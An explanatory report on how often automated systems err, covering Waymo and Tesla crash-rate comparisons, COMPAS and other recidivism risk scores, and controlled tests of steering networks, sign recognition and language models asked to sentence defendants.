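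Teoh and colleagues also found no sign that Waymo's driverless cars are hit from behind unusually often, as they might be if they braked abruptly. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the confidence interval runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often, so the two rates may not differ.

The weak point of this method is that it relies on descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test and looked at 512 crashes for which the federal form named a police agency. The model labelled 237 of them as not worth reporting to the police because the description gave no sign of police involvement. Teoh and colleagues may have missed some crashes for the same reason. But even if they missed half, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37 per cent below the human rate.

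None of the crashes that companies reported in those years was fatal. Human drivers on the same kinds of roads had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of deaths is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo prevents them.

Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. A useful comparison may therefore be possible soon, but Waymo still considers its mileage too low for one and does not publish a separate figure for deaths. It does cite its own simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, though Waymo designed the test as well as the software.

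### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

The human crash rate in these comparisons is an estimate, called a benchmark. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the number of miles people drive. They have to make several choices, some of which greatly affect the estimate.

Drivers do not report every crash. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported.

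Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. The choice of area explains more of this difference than the correction for unreported crashes, which accounts for only a small part. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo uses the county and gives extra weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

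Waymo's approach is better in principle because it compares its cars with people driving on the same streets. It also gives a result more favourable to Waymo, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with about 76 per cent fewer in Teoh and colleagues' data. Even setting Waymo's own injury count against Teoh and colleagues' lower benchmark would leave a 47 per cent reduction, and that comparison would be unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police.

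Both comparisons leave out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Including freeways would lower the human crash rate and unfairly make Waymo look worse.

A simpler mistake is to compare the number of crashes involving human drivers with the number of driverless vehicles that crashed. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless-car company's figures count each of its own vehicles that crashes, so they should be compared with the second rate. Using the first would make its fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

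Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. These are claims against the driver's liability insurance, so they partly measure who was to blame, and a car that other drivers often hit could still have few claims.

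### Objections to the comparison

One common objection is that Waymo's cars are often empty. The Waymo car had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had people inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

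Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. The airbag figures are a good answer, because empty cars make crashes less harmful but cannot explain why there are so many fewer crashes violent enough to deploy airbags.

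The Verge Today reports another objection, from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. The objection is sound for deaths but not for injuries, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and how large the difference from human drivers is, rather than on how far everyone else drives.

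Critics also question the comparison with the average driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so Waymo's results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re's study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Some of Waymo's largest reductions are also in crashes at intersections, which counts against the argument because emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead.

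The average for human drivers is a low standard in one respect, because it includes drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Nobody has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### Tesla's thinner record

Tesla's figures are much harder to interpret. In July 2026, the company's head of AI said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The blog Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had about a 35 per cent chance of the same result.

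By mid-October, Tesla was reporting no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. That is too few miles for a meaningful comparison with Kalra and Paddock's national injury rate, which requires 3.9 million. It is enough for a comparison with Teoh and colleagues' rate for human drivers in Austin, which is higher and so would require only about 2.1 million.

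Neither benchmark fits well, because Tesla's driverless cars keep mainly to slow streets and stay off highways. The injury-free total also excludes all miles from 2025 and any miles driven with a safety monitor in the car. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between June 2025 and January 2026, including two in 2025 that involved minor injuries (CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*).

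On 16 November 2026, NHTSA released crash data that included the Cybercab's first two months of public service (Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, 2026). Cybercabs were involved in eight crashes. Four involved the robotaxi service in Austin, and these all happened at 5 mph or less and caused no injuries. One Cybercab, with a safety monitor on board, drove into a large pothole full of water. Another, carrying a passenger, drove over a raised concrete edge and a sidewalk, then dropped off the kerb. In the other two Austin crashes, another vehicle hit a stationary Cybercab.

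The remaining four crashes involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and Tesla's driver-assistance system was on. One test car hit a passenger car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Two other crashes, in Austin and in Lehi, Utah, caused minor injuries, and one of the injured people went to hospital. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four crashes as confidential business information, which NHTSA's rules allow. Without those descriptions, it is impossible to tell from public data who was at fault or what the system was doing, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

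Researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from the Cybercab's eight crashes because Tesla has not published the car's mileage separately. Without the crash descriptions, they also cannot apply Teoh and colleagues' test of whether a person would have reported each crash, or tell whether several crashes had the same cause.

Without a description of each crash, readers can mistake a crash by a human operator for a software failure, as earlier Tesla reports show. When the company stopped redacting some of these reports in 2026, it emerged that people had been driving two of the cars by remote control when they crashed, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One remote operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

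### A good average can hide a repeated error

A dangerous fault can change an average crash rate so little that hardly anyone would notice, because the average combines every street and situation, and most driving is uneventful. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles at Waymo's current rate and has 67 injury crashes. A software fault then causes five more, each injuring a child near a school bus. The rate rises from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers falls from 82 to 81 per cent.

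Waymo's school-bus violations did not affect its crash rate, because the cars did not hit anyone. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police databases count vehicles. If a driver swerved to avoid a Waymo car and hit a tree, that crash would not count.

Shared software also makes the confidence intervals less reliable for predicting future crash rates. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent, but one bad software release could cause a cluster of them.

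Infobae reports a related criticism from Koopman, who argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. Waymo's figures are more credible than this criticism suggests, because outsiders can check them against federal reports and IIHS reached a broadly similar result. But they measure average harm, and Waymo does not use them to decide whether a new software release is safe enough.

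IIHS's president, David Harkey, is more worried about what happens as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he warns that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location, and to stop redacting entire descriptions. Those changes still would not show what share of stopped school buses the cars fail to wait for, because mileage does not show how many they met.

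## How often risk scores used in sentencing are wrong

Risk scores are easier to study than driverless cars because researchers can list everyone who received a score and look up what each person did next. A score is wrong if someone labeled high-risk does not reoffend (a false positive) or someone labeled low-risk does (a false negative). Researchers count a person as having reoffended if records show a new arrest or conviction.

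### ProPublica's study of Broward County

The best-known study is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. It kept only the scores from before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It then looked for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Its main comparison of errors covers 7,214 people.

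COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 59% |

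Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk. The relative gap was wider at a stricter cutoff, so the choice of cutoff does not explain it. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants.

COMPAS was right for 65 per cent of defendants, while labelling everyone low risk would have been right for 55 per cent. COMPAS also scores the risk of violent crime, and only 20 per cent of the people it rated medium or high on that score were later arrested for a violent offence. Violent reoffending was rare, at about 11 per cent, which makes it hard to predict without many false alarms.

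The study measures how well COMPAS predicts, which also matters where judges see the scores at sentencing, as in the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis. Because Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, the study does not measure how they changed anyone's sentence.

### Why both sides had their numbers right

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that a higher-risk label was correct about equally often for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures, 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, broadly support this.

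Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a score with predictive parity can still have very different false positive rates. The two are linked by an identity:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders not labeled high-risk.

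The identity comes from counting people. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, and a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. The score labels 65 per cent of the reoffenders, or 325 people, high-risk. They make up 60 per cent of everyone labelled high-risk, so about 542 people get that label and 217 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 217 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 43 per cent.

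Now suppose that only 400 of the 1,000 reoffend, and keep PPV and FNR the same. The score catches 260 reoffenders and wrongly labels about 173 of the other 600 people as high-risk, so the false positive rate is only 29 per cent. The score is equally trustworthy in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but a person who would not have reoffended is much more likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group.

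When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. Differing reoffending rates account for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If the white defendants had reoffended at the same rate as the Black defendants, with their positive predictive value and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have risen from 23 to 38 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. The rest of the gap arises mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which came with more false alarms.

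Chouldechova also found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Equalising the false positive rates is possible but creates other problems. If COMPAS kept predictive parity and brought the Black false positive rate down to the white one, it would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. Officials could instead set a different cutoff for each group, but then two people with the same score could get different labels.

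The choice between Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's matters most when a label leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose a court added a year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk label. At Broward County's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who would not have. Northpointe's measure helps a judge who wants to know what a label means, but a score can satisfy it and still produce this disparity, which ProPublica's measure describes more directly.

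The scores also overstate women's risk relative to men's. Within two years, 61 per cent of men with a high score had reoffended, compared with 48 per cent of women. The scores therefore fail even the standard of their vendor, Northpointe, that a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica also made a mistake that left too many reoffenders in its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true two-year reoffending rate at 36 per cent, instead of 45. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first covers only non-reoffenders and the second only reoffenders. But it lowers the share of higher-risk labels that prove right, from 61 to about 52 per cent if the error rates stay exactly the same.

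### Untrained people against COMPAS

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than members of the public. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

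Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with just two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. This correction is fair, but it does not explain why COMPAS does so little better than a formula with two inputs.

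Accuracy depends on the cutoff, so researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested a model that used only age and previous adult crimes on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 cases. Its AUC was 0.72, which is good by the standards of the field. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

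In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that Dressel and Farid had made predicting recidivism too easy for people. Dressel and Farid's participants saw only a few facts, all of them relevant, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Judges have to work through long reports and may never find out what happened to the people they sentence.

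Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with 64 per cent accuracy for people and 65 for COMPAS. The results differed for violent crime, for which only 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, while people were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and only 60 per cent without it. People without feedback did worse because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare these arrests were.

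Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have scored 89 per cent, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Ranking people by risk is a fairer test. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues fitted a statistical model and gave both it and human participants ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use, for 1,954 people on probation. The extra information helped the model but made almost no difference to the participants' predictions. The half of the probationers that participants considered riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later returned to custody, barely better than chance. The figure was 74 per cent for the LSI-R, a widely used risk questionnaire, and 80 per cent for the model.

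Researchers from the earlier study contested these results, according to Scientific American. Neither experiment tested judges, who have training but also see much more irrelevant material than the participants did. Lin and colleagues' conditions were still closer to those in a courtroom than the earlier study's, and their results fit decades of research in which formulas usually predicted better than people. The case for using a formula is therefore fairly strong, though it is much weaker for a complicated one.

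### Neural networks against simpler formulas

Most risk models use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It works like a single neuron with an S-shaped curve in place of the ReLU. A full neural network can also find combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses, for example if unemployment raised the risk only for young people. How much this improves predictions depends on how many such patterns criminal records contain.

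*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes a large public test that the US National Institute of Justice held in 2021. Teams received data on about 18,000 people released on parole in Georgia, including whether the police had arrested them again, and then forecast the chance of a new arrest for 7,807 others. The institute judged the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 (0.7 squared) if the person is arrested and 0.09 (0.3 squared) if not.

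These are the scores for men in their first year on parole:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent for everyone | 0.250 |
| The average rate for everyone | 0.215 |
| The average rate for the person's age, race and sex | 0.210 |
| Winning entries | 0.190 to 0.192 |

The winners had dozens of variables and could use any method, but their error was only about 12 per cent lower than that from giving everyone the average rate. Their results were also similar, although in the category for men in their second year, the best winner had 8.5 per cent less error than the weakest.

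*A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) examined how 25 winning teams built their models. Seventeen used decision trees, ten used neural networks and seven used regression, with many using more than one method. Simpler models did about as well as complex ones, and the synthesis recommends that agencies use simple models with transparent results. The contest did not compare the methods cleanly, because 17 teams combined several into one forecast, but a large advantage for neural networks on this kind of data should still have been visible among the winners.

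Direct comparisons lead to a similar conclusion. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 studies that tried various methods on reoffending data. Logistic regression and closely related methods appeared in seven studies and did best in five. Neural networks appeared in six and did best in one. Four of those six studies had data on roughly 2,000 people or fewer, which is very little for training a network, so the tally may somewhat understate how well networks can perform.

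Poor tuning might also explain why neural networks fail to beat simpler models. *Do Machine Learning Methods Outperform Traditional Statistical Models in Crime Prediction?* tested this by searching systematically for the best network settings. It used data on 5,067 young Americans from a national survey to predict who would ever be arrested, rather than who would reoffend. Of the 437 people in the test group who had been arrested, the tuned network and a plain logistic regression each identified 165, and the regression raised slightly fewer false alarms.

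Recent work in Spain suggests that better data can improve risk scores more than a more complex model can. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a logistic regression tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as in the tool's current training data, and built scoring models that only add up whole-number points but were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi. Much of the gain may come from the extra data, but the models achieved it despite their simple form.

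Singh and Castillo also examined how models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a particular person, whose risk label then depends on which model an agency chose. In their data, the models agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. When the models disagree about someone, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk level that any of them assigns.

Neural networks may be more useful for information that a checklist cannot record. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used large neural networks called language models to analyse text messages from people in correctional facilities. In the men's facility, the AUC reached 0.70 to 0.72, up to 35 per cent higher than with background information alone. But this implies that the background model's AUC was only about 0.53, hardly better than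 guessing. The network's result is about the same as that of the two-input model in Broward County, though the populations differ. The method also required officials to have access to people's messages.

At the other extreme, Oregon's official rules include a three-question tool for people starting probation, as quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). Using so few questions probably sacrifices some accuracy. But there is little evidence that a neural network using ordinary criminal records would be accurate enough to justify a score that nobody can check by hand.

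### What the records leave out

All these error rates depend on official records of arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Police can arrest innocent people, and they never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police solved 46 per cent of reported violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. Some of the "false positives" in Broward County may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

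This is a particular problem when comparing groups. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 40 and 30 per cent. A model trained on them will rate the first group as more dangerous, and a test against the same records will seem to confirm it. Singh and Castillo prefer convictions for this reason, but these can also mislead, because someone may return to prison after release when a court deals with an older crime.

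Researchers also cannot see what people in custody would have done if released. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) includes a test of the VPRAI, a Virginia tool that recommends releasing or detaining people before trial. Its recommendations had an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing. But the test could include only people who were released. When a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, there is often a good reason, such as a stable home, so those people may be safer than others with the same recommendation. The result is evidence against the tool, but it does not prove that the tool would fail if applied to everyone.

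Clerical errors affect both the research and the scores. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75 per cent had COMPAS scores wrongly matched to criminal records because of errors in names or birth dates. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in its main comparison would have someone else's history or be missing part of their own.

The questionnaire can also introduce errors. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* quotes one of the COMPAS questions: "How many of your friends/acquaintances take illegal drugs?" A defendant may misread the question, guess or lie, and the person entering the answer may choose the wrong box. If the question counts towards the score, a wrong answer will often have too small an effect to matter, but for someone near a boundary it can turn a 4 into a 5, which changes the label from low risk to medium risk.

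A wrong birth year could do more damage, because it can distort current age and age at first arrest, which strongly affect the violence score. An official who knows the person may notice the result looks odd, but only if they question the score. Verrey and colleagues mention a low-risk prisoner in New York who stayed in prison because officials relied on COMPAS uncritically.

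## Controlled tests that provoke erratic behaviour

Controlled tests can reveal errors without the arrest records that studies of risk scores rely on to establish which predictions were wrong. Researchers give a system two versions of the same case that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the brightness of a photograph or the sex of a defendant, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ by more than random variation would explain, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. The method cannot detect an error that the system makes in both versions.

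### Altered photographs of roads

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three versions of NVIDIA's steering network on public driving videos. On ordinary test images, all three scored above 99.9 per cent on a measure based on steering error. A search program then made images lighter or darker until one network steered differently from the others. From 2,000 images for each network, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements. In one case, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, towards a guardrail, after the program darkened the image slightly.

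The program used the networks' own weights to find changes that would cause errors, so these numbers are not failure rates for driving at dusk. Pei and colleagues also warn that errors on many of the altered images can share one underlying cause.

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) altered images to resemble ordinary driving conditions such as rain, fog and blur. They tested three networks that had done well in a public steering competition, comparing their steering with a human driver's. An altered image counted as an error if the squared difference was more than five times the usual average, which means the steering was off by more than about 2.2 times the typical amount. They found 6,339 errors and, after looking at the images, judged 130 to be false alarms.

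One network made 4,112 of those errors in fog, nearly two-thirds of the total. It made only 27 errors in rain, while another network made 650. The total is therefore a poor guide to driving networks in general, but the breakdown gives engineers specific faults to fix. Many of the fog errors were also large. Raising the threshold from five to ten times the usual squared error would reduce the three networks' fog errors from 4,448 to 2,801, while errors from simple changes, such as brightness and blur, would fall from 330 to 3.

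Tian and colleagues then retrained one network on some of the altered images. On foggy images it had not trained on, its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10, the same as its original error on unaltered images. This improvement is useful, but the training and test images had the same artificial fog, which may not resemble real fog in camera images. The networks controlled only steering, so the tests could not show whether a car would have slowed down.

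### Marked road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a real stop sign instead of a photograph, adding markings that a passer-by would probably take for graffiti. A network that correctly identified 91 per cent of ordinary test signs classified the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

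Eykholt and colleagues had built the network themselves and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign in the whole scene, using a network called a detector. The title of a reply published the same year states its finding: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector, but this did not show whether it would work on a car that people can buy.

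In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They altered signs using three published methods meant to stop a car from recognising them, including the method of Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the alterations using two publicly available networks. This gave six altered versions of each sign, and they drove each car past each version three times.

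| Car | Type of sign | Altered versions the car missed | Remembers a sign that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Only 2 of the 30 combinations (about 7 per cent) hid a sign, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 52 per cent on unfamiliar networks. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function and were repeated on all three runs. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the three methods because nobody had published the code, but in a preliminary check their versions worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying does not explain the failures.

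Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, because a method that works 60 per cent of the time would fail three times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, which is strong evidence that the published success rates do not carry over to these cars in general.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it stored a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and deleted it only after passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the markings must work every time the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments, and the markings have an independent 85 per cent chance of working at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent.

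Memory makes the opposite error, responding to a sign that is not there, more likely. If a fake sign has only a 15 per cent chance of fooling the car at each moment, it has an 80 per cent chance of fooling it at least once in ten moments, and the car will then remember the sign. Memory also cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because car 1 had no such memory and still recognised all six altered stop signs, while car 2 had it and missed two.

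Wang and colleagues tested camera-based sign recognition in cars with human drivers. They drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and checked whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it stopped. A driverless taxi also has lidar, radar and maps, and a map may already show where the stop signs are. The 7 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied to driverless taxis, and it is unknown how many of these effects would also occur in them.

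### Language models as judges

Unlike COMPAS, the language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and researchers have asked them to decide criminal cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

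Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed.

If sympathy should not matter in an appeal, GPT-4o passed this test and the judges failed. Posner and Saran are reluctant to call it the better judge, since hardly anyone would consider the students qualified to be judges. The sample of judges was also small, with about eight for each version if they were evenly divided. The result does not directly apply to sentencing, where judges often have good reason to consider a defendant's circumstances.

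#### An irrelevant number

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested sentencing more directly. They used Jev, a model that, instead of writing text, chooses among set answers and gives each a probability. It recommended a sentence of three to nine months for the same shoplifting case 5,500 times. Before each recommendation, the researchers told it the sum of two dice, which has nothing to do with the crime.

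When the irrelevant dice total was 3, the average sentence was 6.25 months. When it was 9, the average was 6.55 months, about nine days longer. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals who rolled the same totals gave average sentences of 5.28 and 7.81 months, a difference of 2.53 months, which is about eight times as large.

That comparison probably makes Jev look less influenced by the dice than it is. Its average confidence was never above 18 per cent, so it spread its probabilities widely across the possible sentences. This tends to keep its average sentence close to six months, the middle of the scale, whatever the dice show. The people had also rolled the dice themselves, which may have made the number harder to ignore. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that language models are more easily swayed by irrelevant numbers than people are.

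#### The defendant's characteristics

In the largest of these experiments, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese court judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions to 16 language models.

In the main test, which covered 15 of the models, altering a detail changed the output in more than 15 per cent of judgments on average. Some of this may be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues also looked for changes in a consistent direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model, of which about ten would look significant by chance at the 10 per cent level. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

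The biases often resembled those researchers have found in human courts. When the defendant's sex made a significant difference, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. When household registration made a significant difference, they tended to give people registered in rural areas longer ones. Models that came closer to the real sentences also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits. No model came very close, and the average error was about 65 months.

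Newer and larger models were no fairer in this sample. But Hu and colleagues mainly used small and medium-sized models that do not reason step by step, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* describes a similar test of six models, which produced 3,236 usable answers. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, mainly in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the context. Adding general legal principles to the instructions reduced the gap but did not remove it. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so a judge who read only the explanations would have seen no sign of the bias.

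Researchers can disagree about which details should not matter. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) gave two older models invented Polish theft cases and found differences in how the models treated women with children. They argue that Polish law makes sex, number of children and the value of the stolen item irrelevant to the sentence. Few people would object to ignoring the defendant's sex, but many would expect a thief who steals ten times as much to get a longer sentence.

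#### Names and dialect

The evidence about names is less direct. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for example in negotiations over a car. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable outcomes. Imperatrice and colleagues found only small differences when they varied customers' names, ethnicity and sex in 25,000 pricing decisions by Jev. Neither experiment tested criminal sentencing. Public Health Post's *Jamal vs James* reports an estimate from Florida that a man named Jamal would spend 409 more days in prison than one named James, even though human judges there must use standard score sheets.

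Dialect can reveal a person's background even when their name is hidden. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and the other in Standard American English. Three models rated the African-American versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap generally grew when a model was given both versions together, though not consistently across versions of Meta's Llama model. A court usually sentences one person at a time, so the gap between separate ratings is probably more relevant. The study does not show how much a lower rating would lengthen a sentence.

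#### Consistency compared with human judges

Human judges are not a neutral standard. *Man and machine* lists experiments in which irrelevant numbers, the framing of a question and a person's sex or group influenced judges or jurors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced defendants in two fictional cases that 123 retired judges had also considered. The judges' sentences varied significantly more than the models' did.

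That is an advantage if it gives similar defendants similar sentences. But repeated answers from one model are more like one judge answering many times than like 123 judges with different views. If every court used the same model, any bias in it would affect them all, whereas the biases of individual judges partly offset one another.

### Whether provoked failures matter in ordinary use

The main objection to these tests is that researchers look for failures that may rarely happen. This is a good objection to the results on marked stop signs, because someone has to make the sign and put it up, and even then most of the combinations on commercial cars had no effect. It applies less to the fog results, since fog is common and nobody has to intend any harm.

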